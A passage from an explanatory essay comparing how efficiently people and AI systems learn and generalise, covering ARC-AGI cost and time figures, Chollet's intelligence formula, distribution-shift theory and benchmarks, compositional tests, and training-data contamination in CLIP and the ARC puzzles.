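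It isn't always obvious what counts as an example. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, by the developer mvakde, describes training a small network from scratch on about a thousand ARC puzzles, along with recoloured, rotated and reflected copies of each. The copies contain no new observations, so one could say that the network learned from a thousand puzzles, but they do contain the developer's knowledge that colour and orientation often don't matter to the rule. mvakde dislikes the practice for much this reason and wants to get rid of it.

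### Elapsed time and computation

People usually mean elapsed time when they say that someone learns fast. Elapsed time matters most when there is a deadline or when the task happens in real time, as in driving. But it depends on the hardware and includes delays unrelated to learning. In *RoboARC* (2026), a set of robot puzzles, the median run took about three hours, and replaying the agent's moves took up a quarter of the total time for the puzzle runs.

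People who solved an ARC-AGI-3 game took a median of 8.1 minutes. ARC Prize doesn't give the same figure for Astra. On elapsed time, it reports only that runs with the harness that preserves Astra's reasoning were about 3.66 times as fast as runs with the basic harness.

Times for other systems vary widely. WARC-Agent, which is far weaker than Astra, had about 280 seconds per game in a competition. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) allowed its agents two hours. In *When the harness decides success* (2026), a 12-hour limit stopped two runs of one game after 214 and 236 actions, which is more than three minutes per action. OpenAI estimates from simulations that Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per task in OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. An agent can therefore take longer than a person to play a game even if it makes fewer moves, but it is unknown whether Astra did.

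The ranking can also change when testers measure time instead of actions. WARC-Agent takes 0.74 seconds per action, mostly because it retrains its network after each one. If Graph could take 1,000 actions in the time WARC-Agent takes for 380, Graph would be at 32% and WARC-Agent at 40% after equal time. WARC-Agent's lead would be 8 points instead of 27.

Computation is a fairer measure than time in one respect, because faster chips don't change the number of calculations. For language models, testers often count tokens instead, and the count depends heavily on the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. With the official harness, the model lost its private reasoning after every move and had to work out the game again. When OpenAI let it keep that reasoning and summarise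 long histories, the same weights scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced a sixth as many tokens. There is no agreed way to count computation in people.

### What a game costs

Money is the one resource that testers can easily count for both people and machines. According to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), ARC Prize has argued that cost per task is the most directly comparable measure of their efficiency.

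Astra's best run on the hidden games scored 99.9% and cost $18,817. The set contains 55 games, so this is about $342 a game if the testers ran each game once, which ARC Prize doesn't state. Human participants received $115 for a session in which they tried about nine games, or about $12.78 an attempt. On these figures, Astra cost nearly 27 times as much.

That ratio overstates Astra's relative cost, because human attempts often fail. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games, which total 145 solutions in 342 plays, or 42%. At that rate, each solved game costs about $30 in fees plus a $5 bonus. Some participants received $140 per session instead of $115, which would raise the total to about $42. Astra therefore costs roughly eight to ten times as much as a person per solved game. The hidden games are harder for people than the public ones,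 so the true ratio may be even lower.

ARC Prize also offers a comparison that is more favourable to people. Because most of a participant's fee pays for time and willingness to take part, ARC Prize estimates what the brain's energy would cost at the price of electricity. A brain uses about 20 watts, so at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour a 90-minute session costs 0.6 cents, or 0.067 cents per game. ARC Prize considers this a closer match for the cost of running an AI. Dividing $342 by 0.067 cents would not give the difference in efficiency, however, because the price of using Astra presumably also covers chips, buildings, staff and profit.

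A like-for-like comparison would need Astra's electricity use. Besides, an employer who wants a game solved has to pay the person for their work, not for the electricity they use.

The price gap between agents and people also varies. The NVIDIA agents scored 85.1% on the public games for less than $20 a game, close to the cost of a human attempt. Those games are easier than the hidden ones, and the agents had instructions for building a model of each game as they played.

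Dollar cost is also an unreliable measure of how much work a system did during a run. The system in *Modality-Driven Search* cost $19.69 per puzzle on one set and $38.99 on another, probably because failed requests to the model inflated the bill. Prices also vary between models, so the same amount of work can cost twice as much with one model as with another. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?* (2026) uses a weighted count of tokens, a million of which would cost $15 with GPT-5.4 and $30 with GPT-5.5.

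Training is the largest omission from the usual cost per task for a large language model. mvakde objects that a developer could spend without limit beforehand, until the test puzzles were no longer unfamiliar, and none of that spending would appear on the chart. mvakde's own network scored 44% on the first ARC puzzles for 67 cents, including the cost of training it from scratch.

How much the training cost matters depends on how many tasks share it. If training a model cost $1 billion (an invented figure), that would be about $18 million for each of 55 games, but only $1 for each of a billion tasks. A buyer can reasonably ignore a dollar per task, but someone who wants to know how well the system learns can't ignore the training, because the system has had the same amount of experience in both cases.

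### Chollet's formula

Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency and counts a learner's prior knowledge against its score. The formula uses algorithmic complexity. H(s) is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs s, and H(s|t) is the length of the shortest program that outputs s when given t as input. If t already contains most of s, H(s|t) is small.

Let Sol be the shortest program that performs a task at the required level. Let IS₀ be the learner before it encounters the task, and ISₜ the learner at step t. Three quantities describe how it learned, each as a fraction of H(Sol).

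**Priors** are the part of the solution that the learner brought with it:

P = [H(Sol) − H(Sol|IS₀)] / H(Sol)

**Experience** is the relevant new information that the learner received, added up over all the steps:

E = Σₜ [H(Sol|ISₜ) − H(Sol|ISₜ, dataₜ)] / H(Sol)

This differs from the number of steps. If a fast learner takes in everything it needs in the first ten of 100 steps, the formula doesn't count the 90 steps of repetition that follow, but it counts all 100 for a slow learner that needs them all.

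**Generalisation difficulty** is how far the solution goes beyond what sufficed in training. Let Train be the shortest program that would have done perfectly on the training situations. Then

GD = H(Sol|Train, IS₀) / H(Sol)

Chollet describes generalisation difficulty (GD) as the share of the solution that training explains, but his equation gives the share left unexplained, and his argument depends on the equation's version. Under the equation, GD is zero if the training program already solves the test.

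For each task, the formula divides generalisation difficulty by priors plus experience. It multiplies the result by the value of the required skill, weights it by the probability of each course of training that leads to success, and averages over tasks:

Intelligence = Average over tasks [value × Σ probability × GD / (P + E)]

For example, a game might have a value of 1, certain success and a shortest solution 1,000 bits long. A newcomer starts with 200 of those bits and gets 600 from playing. The best training program, together with what the newcomer already knew, leaves 400 bits unexplained. With each bit count divided by 1,000, the newcomer's score is 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.5.

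A veteran of many similar games starts with 700 bits and gets only 100 from playing, which leaves 200 unexplained. Its score is 0.2 / (0.7 + 0.1) = 0.25. That is half the newcomer's score, even though the veteran learned the game from a sixth of the experience, because it already had so much of the solution at the start. The veteran would probably have ranked first if we had counted moves instead.

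Nobody can calculate these scores exactly for a real person or model. Proving that a program is the shortest means ruling out every shorter one. Some of those may run for a very long time before producing an answer, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. Compressing a file gives an upper limit on its complexity, but P and E depend on differences between complexities, and upper limits on two numbers don't determine their difference. The formula also needs a complete description of the learner at the start, which for a person would mean a complete description of a brain.

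Chollet accepted that fully quantifying priors is generally impractical. He recommended comparing only learners with similar priors. He designed ARC around knowledge he thought people have from birth or soon after, for example that objects persist and that some things act with a purpose.

This controls what a task requires, but not the learner's earlier experience. Liu and colleagues found analogies to things outside the game in 25.7% of successful playthroughs by people and 21.8% of those by agents. One person took an object for a teleport pipe from the Mario games, and one agent compared a game to the puzzle Lights Out. People correctly recognised 4.0% of rules before seeing them operate, and the agents recognised between 7.3% and 11.3%. Earlier experience seems to help the agents at least as much as it helps people.

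A more basic objection is that intelligence may not reduce to efficient learning. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, raises this doubt while accepting that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. Chollet did not claim that his definition was the only correct one. His formula is still useful for the narrower question of who learns faster, because it includes factors that a count of moves leaves out.

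### The words a child hears

The difference in earlier experience looks largest in language. Michael Frank, a psychologist at Stanford, estimated in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023) that language models receive 10,000 to 100,000 times as much language as children. A child who hears 10 million words a year will have heard 100 million by age ten. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens has received about 100,000 times as much.

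But the two haven't reached the same level, since only the model can discuss tax law in several languages. A fairer comparison would count the words a model needs to reach a child's level, which is N(L) with words as the resource.

The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, limits entrants to 100 million words or fewer, which is closer to what a child hears. Its organisers reported that the winners of the first round did better on the competition's tests than models trained on trillions of words, so much of the 100,000-fold difference between models and children isn't necessary for learning grammar. However, the tests don't include holding a conversation, and a model can go over the same text many times, whereas a child hears most sentences once. In the 2024 round, the organisers found that entries that used more computation tended to score higher.

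### A new letter from one example

Tests with handwritten characters are cleaner because everyone gets exactly one example. Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015). They showed people one unfamiliar character and asked them to find another drawing of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. People were wrong 4.5% of the time.

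The researchers' own program was wrong 3.3% of the time, less often than the neural networks they tested. It treated each character as a series of pen strokes, and had learned from other alphabets how strokes usually go together.

Four years later, in 2019, the same researchers published *The Omniglot challenge: a 3-year progress report*. Neural networks had become much better at recognising characters, but many of the new results came from easier versions of the test. Researchers had made less progress on the other tasks, such as drawing a new example or inventing a character that would fit an alphabet. The report long predates today's agents, so it is evidence about what one-example learning involves, not about whether people or agents are better at it now.

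The people and the program also had more to draw on than "one example". The people had been reading and writing for most of their lives, and the program already had knowledge of strokes and other alphabets. Without this earlier experience, the result would have been very different.

### Did evolution do people's training for them?

Optimists answer the example of the teenage driver by pointing out that evolution and the senses gave people their own pretraining, and they can answer the figures about words the same way.

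Chollet answers that evolution passes on very little information. It can record only what affected survival and stayed stable for a very long time, so people can't be born with much specifically human knowledge. The size of the human genome partly supports him. Its roughly 3 billion letters, at two bits each, hold about 750 megabytes, and only some of that concerns the brain.

This argument works well against the idea that evolution supplied a library of facts, but less well against the idea that it supplied a good way of learning. A short program can greatly reduce the experience a learner needs, and Chollet's own measure of priors counts how relevant the starting knowledge is, not how much space it takes up. Knowing that the world consists of objects might take few bits to write down and still help with every game in ARC-AGI-3.

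The argument from the senses has a similar weakness. Children blind from birth still learn to talk, so images can't be essential, although these children do have touch, hearing and people who respond to them. In the 2024 BabyLM round, no entry in the track for models trained on both images and text beat the organisers' baselines, though perhaps nobody has yet found the right way to use the images.

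A bigger problem with the optimists' reply is that it also applies to models. People wrote nearly everything a language model reads, and they had brains that evolution shaped and childhoods spent seeing and hearing the world. The text contains the results of that experience, already put into words. If evolution counts towards a person's total, some of it should count towards the model's too.

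## Measuring generalisation when the training data are known

A researcher who trains a model from scratch has a complete record of its earlier experience, which nobody has for a person. The researcher can therefore choose a test that differs from the training data in a known way and measure how much worse the model does on it.

In the basic design, researchers train a model on data from one distribution, the source. They then test it on source data held back from training and on data from a different distribution, the target. The difference between the two scores is the generalisation gap.

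Suppose the task is to answer yes or no, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Let h(x) be the model's answer for input x, and let f_S(x) and f_T(x) be the correct answers in the source and the target. The expected errors are

ε_S(h) = average of |h(x) − f_S(x)| over inputs from the source

ε_T(h) = average of |h(x) − f_T(x)| over inputs from the target

Each wrong answer counts as 1 and each right answer as 0, so the expected error is the share of wrong answers. A tumour detector that misclassifies 5% of slides from familiar hospitals and 20% of slides from a new one has a gap of 15 percentage points.

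### A limit on the target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how large the target error can be:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ · d(S, T) + λ

The term d(S, T) measures how far apart the two distributions are. Any two classifiers that the training method could have produced will disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. d(S, T) is twice the largest difference between these two fractions for any such pair. The term λ is the sum of the source and target errors of h*, the classifier that does best on both distributions together.

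The proof takes three steps:

1. On the source, h and h* can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so they disagree at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*) of the time.
2. On the target, their rate of disagreement can be higher by at most ½ · d(S, T).
3. On the target, h can be wrong only where it disagrees with h* or where h* is wrong too, which adds at most ε_T(h*).

If the tumour detector's source error is 5%, the largest difference in disagreement is 20 points and λ is 4%, its error at the new hospital is at most 29%. The true error could be 20% or even 5%, because the formula gives only an upper limit.

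The ceiling is also of little use unless λ is small, and nobody can check λ without labelled examples from the target. In the grid game where red and yellow swap roles, the frames look the same before and after the swap, so d(S, T) is zero. But if the swap changes the best move in 60% of frames, any fixed rule for choosing moves gets each of those frames wrong either before or after the swap, so λ and the ceiling are both at least 60%.

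For large neural networks there is a further problem. A researcher has to estimate d(S, T) from samples, which adds another term to the formula:

4 · √{[2v · ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)] / m}

Here m is the number of unlabelled inputs from each distribution, and δ is the chance the researcher accepts that the limit will fail. The VC dimension, v, is the largest number of inputs that the available classifiers can label in every possible way. If v and m are both a million, this term alone is more than 21, although an error rate can't exceed 1. The theorem also assumes that the classifier has stopped learning, whereas an agent in an unfamiliar game can learn from its own moves.

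### What real shifts cost

Because theory gives such loose limits, most of what researchers know about generalisation comes from experiments. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, collected ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice. Five of them show the range:

| Task | What differs in the test | Score without the shift | Score with the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming animals in camera-trap photos | Other cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 |
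| Finding tumours in tissue slides | Another hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Finding wheat heads in photos | Fields on another continent | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Judging whether comments are toxic | Worst-scoring demographic group instead of the average | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| Completing computer code | Other code repositories | 75.4 | 67.9 |

The rows use different measures, so the sizes of the drops aren't comparable with one another.

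A score can also drop because the new data are harder, even for a model trained on similar data. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, for example, which makes the heads harder to pick out. To separate the two causes, Koh and colleagues trained a second model on a mixture of source and target photos and tested both models on the same target photos. The second model scored 63.3 and the first 49.6, so the difference was due to the training data. Of the five tasks in the table, only wheat has this stricter comparison. The new hospital's slides may also be harder, in which case the shift explains only part of the 23-point drop.

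The researchers also chose the ten datasets because models did badly on them. They left out real shifts that caused no large drop in performance, such as those between different users' reviews of restaurants and shops. WILDS is therefore good evidence that ordinary shifts can cause large drops, but not that they usually do.

### Special training methods against ordinary training

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average error over all the training examples and ignores which hospital or camera each one came from. Many researchers have tried to do better by using that information. On the toxicity task in WILDS, a method that concentrates on the worst-scoring group raised the score from 56.0 to 70.0. On most of the other tasks, such methods brought no improvement. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features that have the same relation to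 the correct answer in every part of the training data, halved the score on animal photos.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with eight special methods on a much larger scale. Its software, DomainBed, included seven image datasets, each with several domains, such as photos, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid one domain at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the hidden one, training 45,900 neural networks in total. Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy, and the special methods averaged between 65.5% and 67.2%. Earlier papers had reported larger advantages for special methods, but had compared them with weaker versions of ordinary training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a bigger network, more varied distortions of the training images and careful tuning.

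They also showed that a method's score can depend heavily on how researchers choose its settings. In one of their datasets, made up of coloured digits, the link between colour and correct answer changes from domain to domain. When they chose the settings using data from the training domains, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. Using data from the test domain instead raised IRM to 70.2% and ordinary training to 58.5%. IRM could cope with the change of colours, but finding the right settings required data from the domain that was supposed to be new.

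The result has held up fairly well. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) calls the success of ordinary training a "persistent puzzle" and cites another 2025 finding that a better-tuned version of ordinary training beat all recent special methods on DomainBed. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) instead credits two special methods, SWAD and MIRO, with the best results. So no special method has a lead that everyone accepts.

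### Accuracy on the line

If special methods add so little, a model's score under a shift may depend mostly on how good the model is in general. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Accuracy on the Line* by plotting accuracy on the source against accuracy on the target for more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks. After they rescaled the accuracies to spread out values near 0% and 100%, the points for many shifts lay almost exactly on a straight line. Among 219 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation in scores on a remake of the test. With more training data or longer training, a model moved along the same line.

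Models usually scored much lower on the remade tests than on the originals, while people do about as well on both. A small change that people hardly notice therefore reduced the models' accuracy, though by an amount that was predictable from their original scores.

Miller and colleagues offered a simple mathematical model of why a line might appear. Suppose two classes of input form two round clouds of points, and the shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ. It may also move them in a random direction, which hardly matters if the inputs have very many dimensions. Then, approximately,

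Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 84.1% accuracy on the source (one standard deviation) gets 75.8% on the target, and one with 97.7% (two standard deviations) gets 91.9%.

The line doesn't always hold. On the tumour slides, models that were about 95% accurate at familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new one. A hospital that tested only on its own slides could not have told these models apart. Researchers have since developed methods for predicting a model's accuracy under a shift without labelled target data, but *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that they fail where the training data contain strong spurious correlations, meaning features that accompany the right answer without determining it.

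People don't always outperform models either. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) compares people and models on increasingly distorted images. The models were typically more accurate than people when the distortion was slight. Accuracy fell for both as distortion increased, and at moderate levels people's mistakes were more like other people's than like the models'.

### Effective robustness

A model can do better under a shift just because it does better at everything. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a way to subtract this effect. They fitted a line to the scores of ordinary models, from which they could read off β(x), the target accuracy to expect from a model with source accuracy x. Effective robustness is the amount by which a model exceeds that expectation:

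ρ = target accuracy − β(source accuracy)

Their paper compares a model that falls from 80% to 75% with one that falls from 90% to 76%. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the shift halves an ordinary model's odds of being right. A source accuracy of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, which become 2 to 1, or 66.7%. A source accuracy of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, which become 4.5 to 1, or 81.8%. The effective robustness of the two models is then

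75 − 66.7 = +8.3 points, and 76 − 81.8 = −5.8 points

The less accurate model is the more robust one, although it scores a point lower on the target.

Taori and colleagues calculated this for 204 ImageNet models and found values close to zero for most of them. Resistance to artificial distortions rarely carried over to natural ones. One model trained on images with altered colour saturation lost 1% of its accuracy when tested on such images, while a standard model lost 12%. It lost 18% on natural changes between video frames, and the standard model lost 19%.

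Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped with several natural shifts. On the remade ImageNet test, the best model trained this way had an effective robustness of 2.1 points. A large dataset wasn't enough on its own, since a model trained on 300 million Google images scored −0.23. These results give some support to the optimists' premise that breadth of training is what matters, but the benefit in these older image models was small.

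*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) applies the same kind of correction to language models. It removes the effect of in-domain performance before checking whether models that do well on one out-of-distribution test also do well on another. Otherwise, two tests could appear to measure a common ability to generalise when both mostly measure how well a model does the original task.

### New combinations of familiar parts

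Optimists also claim that most new tasks are new combinations of familiar parts. Researchers can test this by training a model on all the parts but only some of the combinations.

In SCAN, which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published in 2018, a network translates commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. When the researchers held back a random selection of commands from training, their networks translated more than 99% of them correctly. In another test, the training data contained "jump" only on its own, but included other verbs in every kind of phrase, such as "walk twice". The networks then translated about 1% of the longer "jump" commands, such as "jump twice", correctly.

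COGS, by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen (2020), tests the same ability by having a model translate English sentences into a logical notation. For example, a noun that appeared only as a subject in training may appear as an object in the test. Accuracy was 96% to 99% on familiar kinds of sentence and 16% to 35% on the new combinations.

Lake and Baroni returned to the problem with human participants in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). They gave 25 people a few examples of an invented language in which words stood for coloured circles or for operations on them. If "dax" means a red circle and "fep" means "three times", then "dax fep" means three red circles. People interpreted about 81% of the new instructions correctly. A neural network given the same examples scored about 82% and made some of the same kinds of mistake.

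This is one of the few experiments to give people and a machine the same unfamiliar instructions after the same examples, and they performed about equally well. However, the network had practised on a long series of similar puzzles, each with new meanings for the words, so it was already an expert at learning small languages of this type. It still failed when SCAN required longer sequences than any in its training. DeepMind's AdA had a similar advantage from its training tasks.

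Large language models have since beaten the original SCAN results. In 2022, Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google got at least 99% accuracy on SCAN, including its longer commands, by giving a model 14 examples that showed how to break a command into simpler ones. But the model's training data were not public and SCAN had been online for years, so it is unclear whether the model had already seen SCAN in training.

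In studies where researchers control the training data, models still struggle with new combinations of familiar features. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) trained image models on some combinations of features, tested them on others, and found that accuracy fell by 27% to 95%. More data from the same combinations did not solve the problem, but a greater variety of concepts helped, which agrees with Taori and colleagues' findings on varied data.

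### Held-out levels in games

The equivalent design for agents is to train them on some levels of a game and test them on others. Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI built Procgen for this in 2019. It consists of 16 simple video games. A program can generate unlimited new levels for each game, so researchers can choose exactly how many an agent trains on.

Agents trained on few levels did well on those levels but badly on new ones, apparently because they had learned what to do in particular places instead of how to play. In some games, an agent needed as many as 10,000 training levels before it did as well on new levels as on the ones it had trained on. In several games, agents trained on more levels eventually did better even on the training levels, perhaps because the variety led them to learn strategies that worked across levels.

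Procgen tests what Chollet calls local generalisation. It measures how well an agent plays a new level after training has ended, not how quickly it learns a new game. Its results still lend some support to the sceptics' doubts about hidden games in a known format.

### Are these tests really out-of-distribution?

A test can hold out a whole category from the training data and still contain little that is new. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) studied models that predict properties of materials. Each test held out every material that contained a certain element, contained an element from a certain row or column of the periodic table, or had a certain type of structure. The models did well on most of these tests, but most of the held-out materials were in regions that the training data covered well, so the models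 were interpolating, or filling in gaps between known cases. For instance, a model that has seen compounds of sodium and rubidium can make a good guess about those of potassium, which lies between them in the same column of the periodic table. On the tests that did go beyond the training data, more training data helped little and sometimes made the results worse.

Image tests have the same weakness. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) measured how different the domains in standard benchmarks are and found that they are not well separated. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) had already pointed out that the DomainBed rules do not deal with pretrained weights. Weights pretrained on a large set of other images may already contain information about the "unseen" domain.

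The clearest case is CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model trained on captioned images from the web, which did unusually well on drawings and other renditions of objects. Other researchers removed near-copies of the test images from its training data, and it still did well. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) argues that removing near-copies wasn't enough, because many other drawings remained. For the paper, researchers built a classifier to separate natural photos from renditions, trained CLIP on photos alone, and concluded that its original success came from having seen renditions in training. Taori and colleagues had raised the same doubt in 2020 about models trained on Instagram images.

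The design of WILDS partly answers the objection that such tests measure only interpolation. No model can generalise to an arbitrary shift, so Koh and colleagues chose test domains similar enough to the training domains for the problem to be solvable. Hospitals resemble one another, as do cameras, and a model that fails at a new hospital has a serious fault even if the task counts as interpolation. People may well interpolate too when they learn a new job.

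I think this reply works for failures but not for successes. A model that fails on a nearby task will probably do no better on a more distant one of the same kind. But when a model succeeds on a task labelled "out-of-distribution", it may only have interpolated between training examples, and a researcher has to compare the test with the training data to find out. Such a comparison changed the explanation of a famous result for CLIP.

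## Testing novelty when the training data are unknown

The largest commercial models are trained on much of the public internet, on private sources, and on practice tasks that the companies wrote or generated themselves. Outsiders can't see this data. They can sometimes prove that a test was in it, for instance if the model can finish a test question word for word after reading the first half, but proving that a test was absent would mean searching all of the data.

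Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in the training data. A task free of contamination can still be familiar, because the model may have trained on thousands of tasks of the same kind.

### What CLIP had seen

The CLIP experiments mentioned earlier show how much this distinction matters. OpenAI did not release CLIP's training images, but other developers trained an open version on LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images that anyone can search.

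Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, searched CLIP's training data for images from ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings of the kinds of object that ImageNet shows in photos. They found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the drawings, compared with 0.04% when they searched ImageNet's own training photos. Similar images clearly helped CLIP, which named about 35% of the drawings correctly when the training data held nothing much like them and up to 69% when the data included a copy.

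The researchers then removed 8.3 million training images that were more similar to a test drawing than anything in ImageNet was, and retrained the model. Its accuracy on the drawings fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model that was trained only on ImageNet and was equally good at recognising ordinary photos would have scored about 14%. Close copies therefore explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

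But *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* pointed out that many other drawings remained. Renditions still made up at least 6.4% of the training images after the researchers removed the close matches to six different tests. A model trained on 57 million images that were almost all photos scored 17.8% on tests of renditions, while one trained on as many images picked at random from LAION scored 39.6%. Replacing 13 million of the photos with renditions raised the score from 17.8% to 40.8%.

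The two studies are compatible. CLIP could recognise a sketch of a dog without having seen a nearly identical one, but it needed to have seen many sketches, whatever their subject. A model that recognised a sketched dog after seeing photos of dogs and sketches of cats would still be combining familiar parts in a new way, which optimists think is all that most new tasks require. This would not be evidence that a model can learn to recognise drawings from photos alone.

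The researchers had to sort the training images and retrain CLIP many times to reach this conclusion. Outsiders can't do either with a closed commercial model, so they have to choose tests that are unlikely to be in its training data.

### Private test sets

The most direct precaution is to keep the test questions secret. If they don't leak, a developer can't have trained a model on them. Some risk remains with commercial models, because testing one involves sending the questions to its developer's servers.

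A secret test can also reveal contamination in a public one. GSM8K is a popular public set of school maths problems, and GSM1k is a newer, unpublished set in the same style. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) describes a 2024 comparison in which models systematically did better on the public problems, by up to 8%. The two sets are meant to be equally difficult, so the most likely explanation is that some models had seen the public problems or close copies.

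Keeping a test's tasks secret doesn't stop a developer from training on a huge number of similar tasks. The organisers of the ARC puzzles believe this happened with their first two tests.

### How ARC-AGI-1 and 2 lost their novelty

In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the two older sets of ARC puzzles, each puzzle gives pairs of grids as examples. A typical puzzle takes people about 30 seconds in the first set and about five minutes in the second, where the rules have more steps. The organisers scored models on private puzzles and tried to make each puzzle different from the others and from anything on the web.

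Progress on the ARC-AGI puzzles was slow for years. The winning program in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by trying out combinations of hand-written operations. In the 2025 competition, the best entry solved 24% of ARC-AGI-2. Large commercial models then improved quickly, and the best scores on both sets have passed 90%. ARC Prize has verified that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1.

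*ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could prepare a model for private puzzles without seeing any of them:

1. Ask a model to invent more puzzles like the public ones.
2. Have it solve them.
3. Check the solutions automatically.
4. Train the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions, and start again.

This loop can produce millions of puzzles. If the public and private puzzles are alike, most of the private ones will closely resemble something the model has practised, leaving it little to work out during the test. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened with the leading models, deliberately or by accident. The technique is publicly known, and the NVIDIA team that won the 2025 competition also used generated puzzles.

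The foundation's evidence includes part of the reasoning produced by one model, Gemini 3 Deep Think. During testing, the model received each grid as rows of digits, with instructions that mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Its reasoning nevertheless labelled 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses when it displays the puzzles to people.

Gemini had almost certainly seen ARC material in training. A lucky guess is unlikely, because a model that assigned ten colours to ten digits at random would get both of these colours right only once in 90 tries on average. The usual numbering of colours in computer terminals doesn't explain the match, because there 3 is yellow and 6 is cyan.

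But the model could have seen that material without training on generated puzzles. The public ARC puzzles have been online since 2019, along with software that displays them in colour and extensive discussion, so a model could have learned the colour code from ordinary web pages. Knowing the code isn't enough to solve a puzzle. The remark also appeared in only one model's output, so it can't explain the other models' high scores.

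A better test would be to present the private puzzles in an unfamiliar form, for example with random symbols instead of digits and hexagonal cells instead of square ones. If a model's score fell much further than people's, that would support the foundation's explanation.

The foundation attributes only part of the progress to practice. It thinks that models which reason at length before answering have some real ability to adapt to new tasks, and it notes that models without such reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. It thinks reasoning models can handle tasks that differ somewhat from their training, and that training on millions of similar puzzles would make that difference very small.

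The ARC Prize Foundation concluded that private tasks should differ in kind from public ones, and it designed the games in ARC-AGI-3 that way.

### How alike are two games?

To make games that differ in kind, designers need a way to judge how similar two games are. The foundation used a test that compares the lengths of computer programs that solve them. If a single program that solves both games is at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined, the games are probably too alike.

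With L₁ and L₂ for the lengths of the separate programs and J for the length of the joint one, the saving is

saving = 1 − J / (L₁ + L₂)

If the separate programs have 100 lines each and the joint program has 90, the saving is 1 − 90/200, or 55%, so the games are too alike. If the joint program had 150 lines, the saving would be 25% and both games could stay.

The reasoning is the same as in Chollet's formula, which measures a learner's prior knowledge by how much that knowledge shortens the solution. If two games share an underlying rule, a joint program has to describe that rule only once, so it is shorter than two separate programs combined.

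The test is quite lenient, though, because it rejects two games only when their solutions are almost identical. A program that solves both games also solves each one, so it can't be shorter than the shortest program for either. If the shortest program for each game were 100 lines, the joint program would need at least 100 lines and could save at most 50%. A 90-line joint program is possible only if whoever wrote the separate programs missed a shorter solution. In the example with 150 lines, half of each solution is shared, yet the games pass.

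Games of unequal size can pass as different even more easily. Suppose the shortest solution to a large game has 160 lines and already contains the whole 40-line solution to a small one. A joint program for both games needs 160 lines, compared with 200 for two separate programs, a saving of only 20%. The two games would count as different, although a player who had mastered the large one would have nothing left to learn in the small one.

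The designers also required each game to differ from existing video games. But they could not compare their games with the models' training data, and a developer who generated thousands of practice games might by chance produce one that closely resembled a private game.

### Tasks newer than the model

Another way to rule out copying is to use tasks created after the training cutoff, the date when the developer finished collecting training data. Sharma and Chopra give the example of LiveCodeBench, a programming test that keeps adding new problems. Such a test doesn't have to stay secret, because a model can't have trained on problems written after its cutoff.

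A problem published after a model's training cutoff may still be of an old type. Many new programming competition problems, for example, call for well-known techniques in a slightly different setting. A test built from recent problems also goes out of date whenever a developer releases a model with a later cutoff. And if an agent can search the web, it may find a solution posted after the problem appeared.

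A model's results on problems published before and after its training cutoff can be hard to compare. Suppose a model solves 80% of the older problems and 65% of the newer ones. It may have memorised some of the older ones, or the newer ones may be harder. A tester could distinguish these explanations by checking whether people's scores fell by the same amount.

### Familiar tasks with one thing changed

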